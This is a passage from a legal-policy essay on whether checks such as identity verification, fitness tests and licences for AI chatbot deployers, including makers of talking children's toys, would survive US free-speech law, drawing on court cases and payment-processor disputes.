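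Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions, and that it allows lawful purchases. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. A developer whose game disappeared could therefore complain to the shop, the processor or the card company, and each could blame another. Deployers who buy access through a cloud company could face the same problem. Itch.io began restoring free adult works about a week later, but payment companies remained an obstacle to restoring paid ones.

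Some of the games were vile, and a shop is entitled to refuse them. The danger to expression arose because several companies applied a vague rule, and each had more to lose from a scandal than from turning away a small customer. AI providers are in a similar position, and holding them responsible for what their deployers do would give them more reason to refuse anything controversial.

### Losing anonymity

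An identity check takes away a deployer's anonymity, though it doesn't limit what the deployer can say. Someone running a chatbot that helps employees report corruption, or advises people on leaving a violent partner, may have good reasons to stay anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a $100 fine for a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax.

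Even a permit that is free and granted automatically can restrict speech too much. A village in Ohio required people to register with the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause. The village apparently never refused anyone, but in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck the rule down as it applied to religious and political visitors, partly because it ended their anonymity and prevented them from speaking spontaneously. A law that made every deployer identify itself, including those running political chatbots, would face the same objection.

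A provider's private check is less intrusive than public disclosure because readers don't have to learn the deployer's name. Most deployers pay by card, so their bank already knows who they are. But a provider that keeps passport images can lose them or have to hand them to the police. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a company that handled its customer service. A provider could reduce this risk by recording that a customer passed the check and then deleting the passport image, though that would make the record less useful for tracing a fraudster.

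Courts have recently become more tolerant of identity checks that protect children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring adult websites to verify visitors' ages. But the trend isn't uniform. In August 2026 the Sixth Circuit said in *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti*, a case about a Tennessee law on age checks for social media, that a threatened loss of free speech could count as irreparable harm before a state had enforced its law. These cases concern who may receive speech, so they only indirectly support checks on the businesses that produce it.

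### Toys, advisers and newspapers

Supporters of vetting can rightly reply that selling a toy or financial advice is commerce, which governments already regulate. But newspapers and books are commerce too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, so a product doesn't lose free-speech protection just because a company sells it to minors.

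A better distinction comes from *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had convictions for offences that included taking a client's money, and the American securities regulator had revoked his firm's registration as an investment adviser. He kept publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court let him continue because the law on advisers covered advice tailored to a particular client, but not genuine publications that gave every reader the same advice. The regulator could therefore apply a character test to Lowe as an adviser but not as a publisher.

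A chatbot that asks about somebody's pension and recommends what to sell acts like an adviser. One that answers questions about a financial newspaper's articles is much closer to a publication, even if its wording varies from reader to reader. A government could require a fitness test for the first but not the second. Some products would fall in between, such as a newspaper's chatbot that a reader asks about his own mortgage, but courts already deal with similar borderline cases.

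For toys, the clearest distinction is between how a product works and which ideas it expresses. A rule that a toy bear must not record when switched off has nothing to do with opinions. Dobson Santiago supports a similar distinction but admits that it is difficult to apply to chatbots, whose design and output are often the same thing. A rule against telling a five-year-old how to light matches does restrict speech, but it is easier to justify than a rule against "inappropriate" stories because it addresses a specific physical danger and doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

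Supporters also point out that unsafe products silence people. A journalist who expects strangers to make fake nude images of her may stop posting photographs or leave a platform, so people aren't equally free to speak when the government does nothing. This is a good reason to act against such tools, but the rules still need to be well written. In a filing quoted in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), xAI argued that Minnesota's law had no exception for consent, medical images or political parody, and applied even to images that nobody shared. The state's highest court had upheld an earlier Minnesota law on sharing intimate images, partly because it covered only images shared intentionally and without consent.

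Relying on lawsuits instead of vetting would still burden speech. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* warns that developers who face broad liability will restrict their models' output, starting with some of the information users find most useful. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that courts can still punish output the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as defamation. But a provider that expects ruinous claims may block much lawful advice along with the unprotected output. Confirming a deployer's identity once might restrict speech less than that.

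### Which checks could survive

The objection affects the possible checks very differently. This is a judgement from the cases above, since no court has ruled on a general vetting requirement for deployers:

| Check | Danger to expression | What a government would need to defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and card details | Very small | Little, if people without a card have another way to pay |
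| Identity | Loss of anonymity | Confidential records, no discretion to refuse, and an exemption for political and religious chatbots |
| Registered business and owners | Excludes individuals and informal groups | A simple alternative for people who have no company |
| Declared purpose | An official may reject purposes he dislikes | Questions about audience and risk, never about opinions |
| Fitness test | Discretion over who may speak | A limit to a few risky services, specific criteria and an exemption for publishers |
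| Licence | Delay, conditions and the threat of revocation | The same limits as a fitness test, plus deadlines, written reasons and prompt review by a court |

A provider can lawfully impose any of these on its own customers, but it would threaten expression less if it followed similar rules. It could also publish every request it receives from an official to refuse or remove a deployer. Officials could still make secret threats, but a deployer would have some chance of bringing a case like *Vullo*, and a provider would have a ready answer to an improper request.

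A licence for makers of children's chatbots could adapt the safeguards from *Freedman*. The agency might have 28 days to decide, as Chicago's park authority did. To refuse Bramble a licence, it would have to show a court that the bear or the company posed a specific danger. A new bear could stay off sale for that short period. If Bramble were already selling the bear, preserving the status quo would mean letting sales continue unless the agency had evidence of an immediate danger to children.

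The criteria would also have to be ones that an examiner could apply fairly to applicants they dislike. Suppose one company sells a talking toy bear that tells Bible stories and another sells one whose stories feature a child with two mothers. An examiner could ask both companies how their bears respond when a child finds matches, who can switch the bears off and where the recordings go. If both gave safe answers, the examiner would have to approve both, and parents could choose which stories they wanted.
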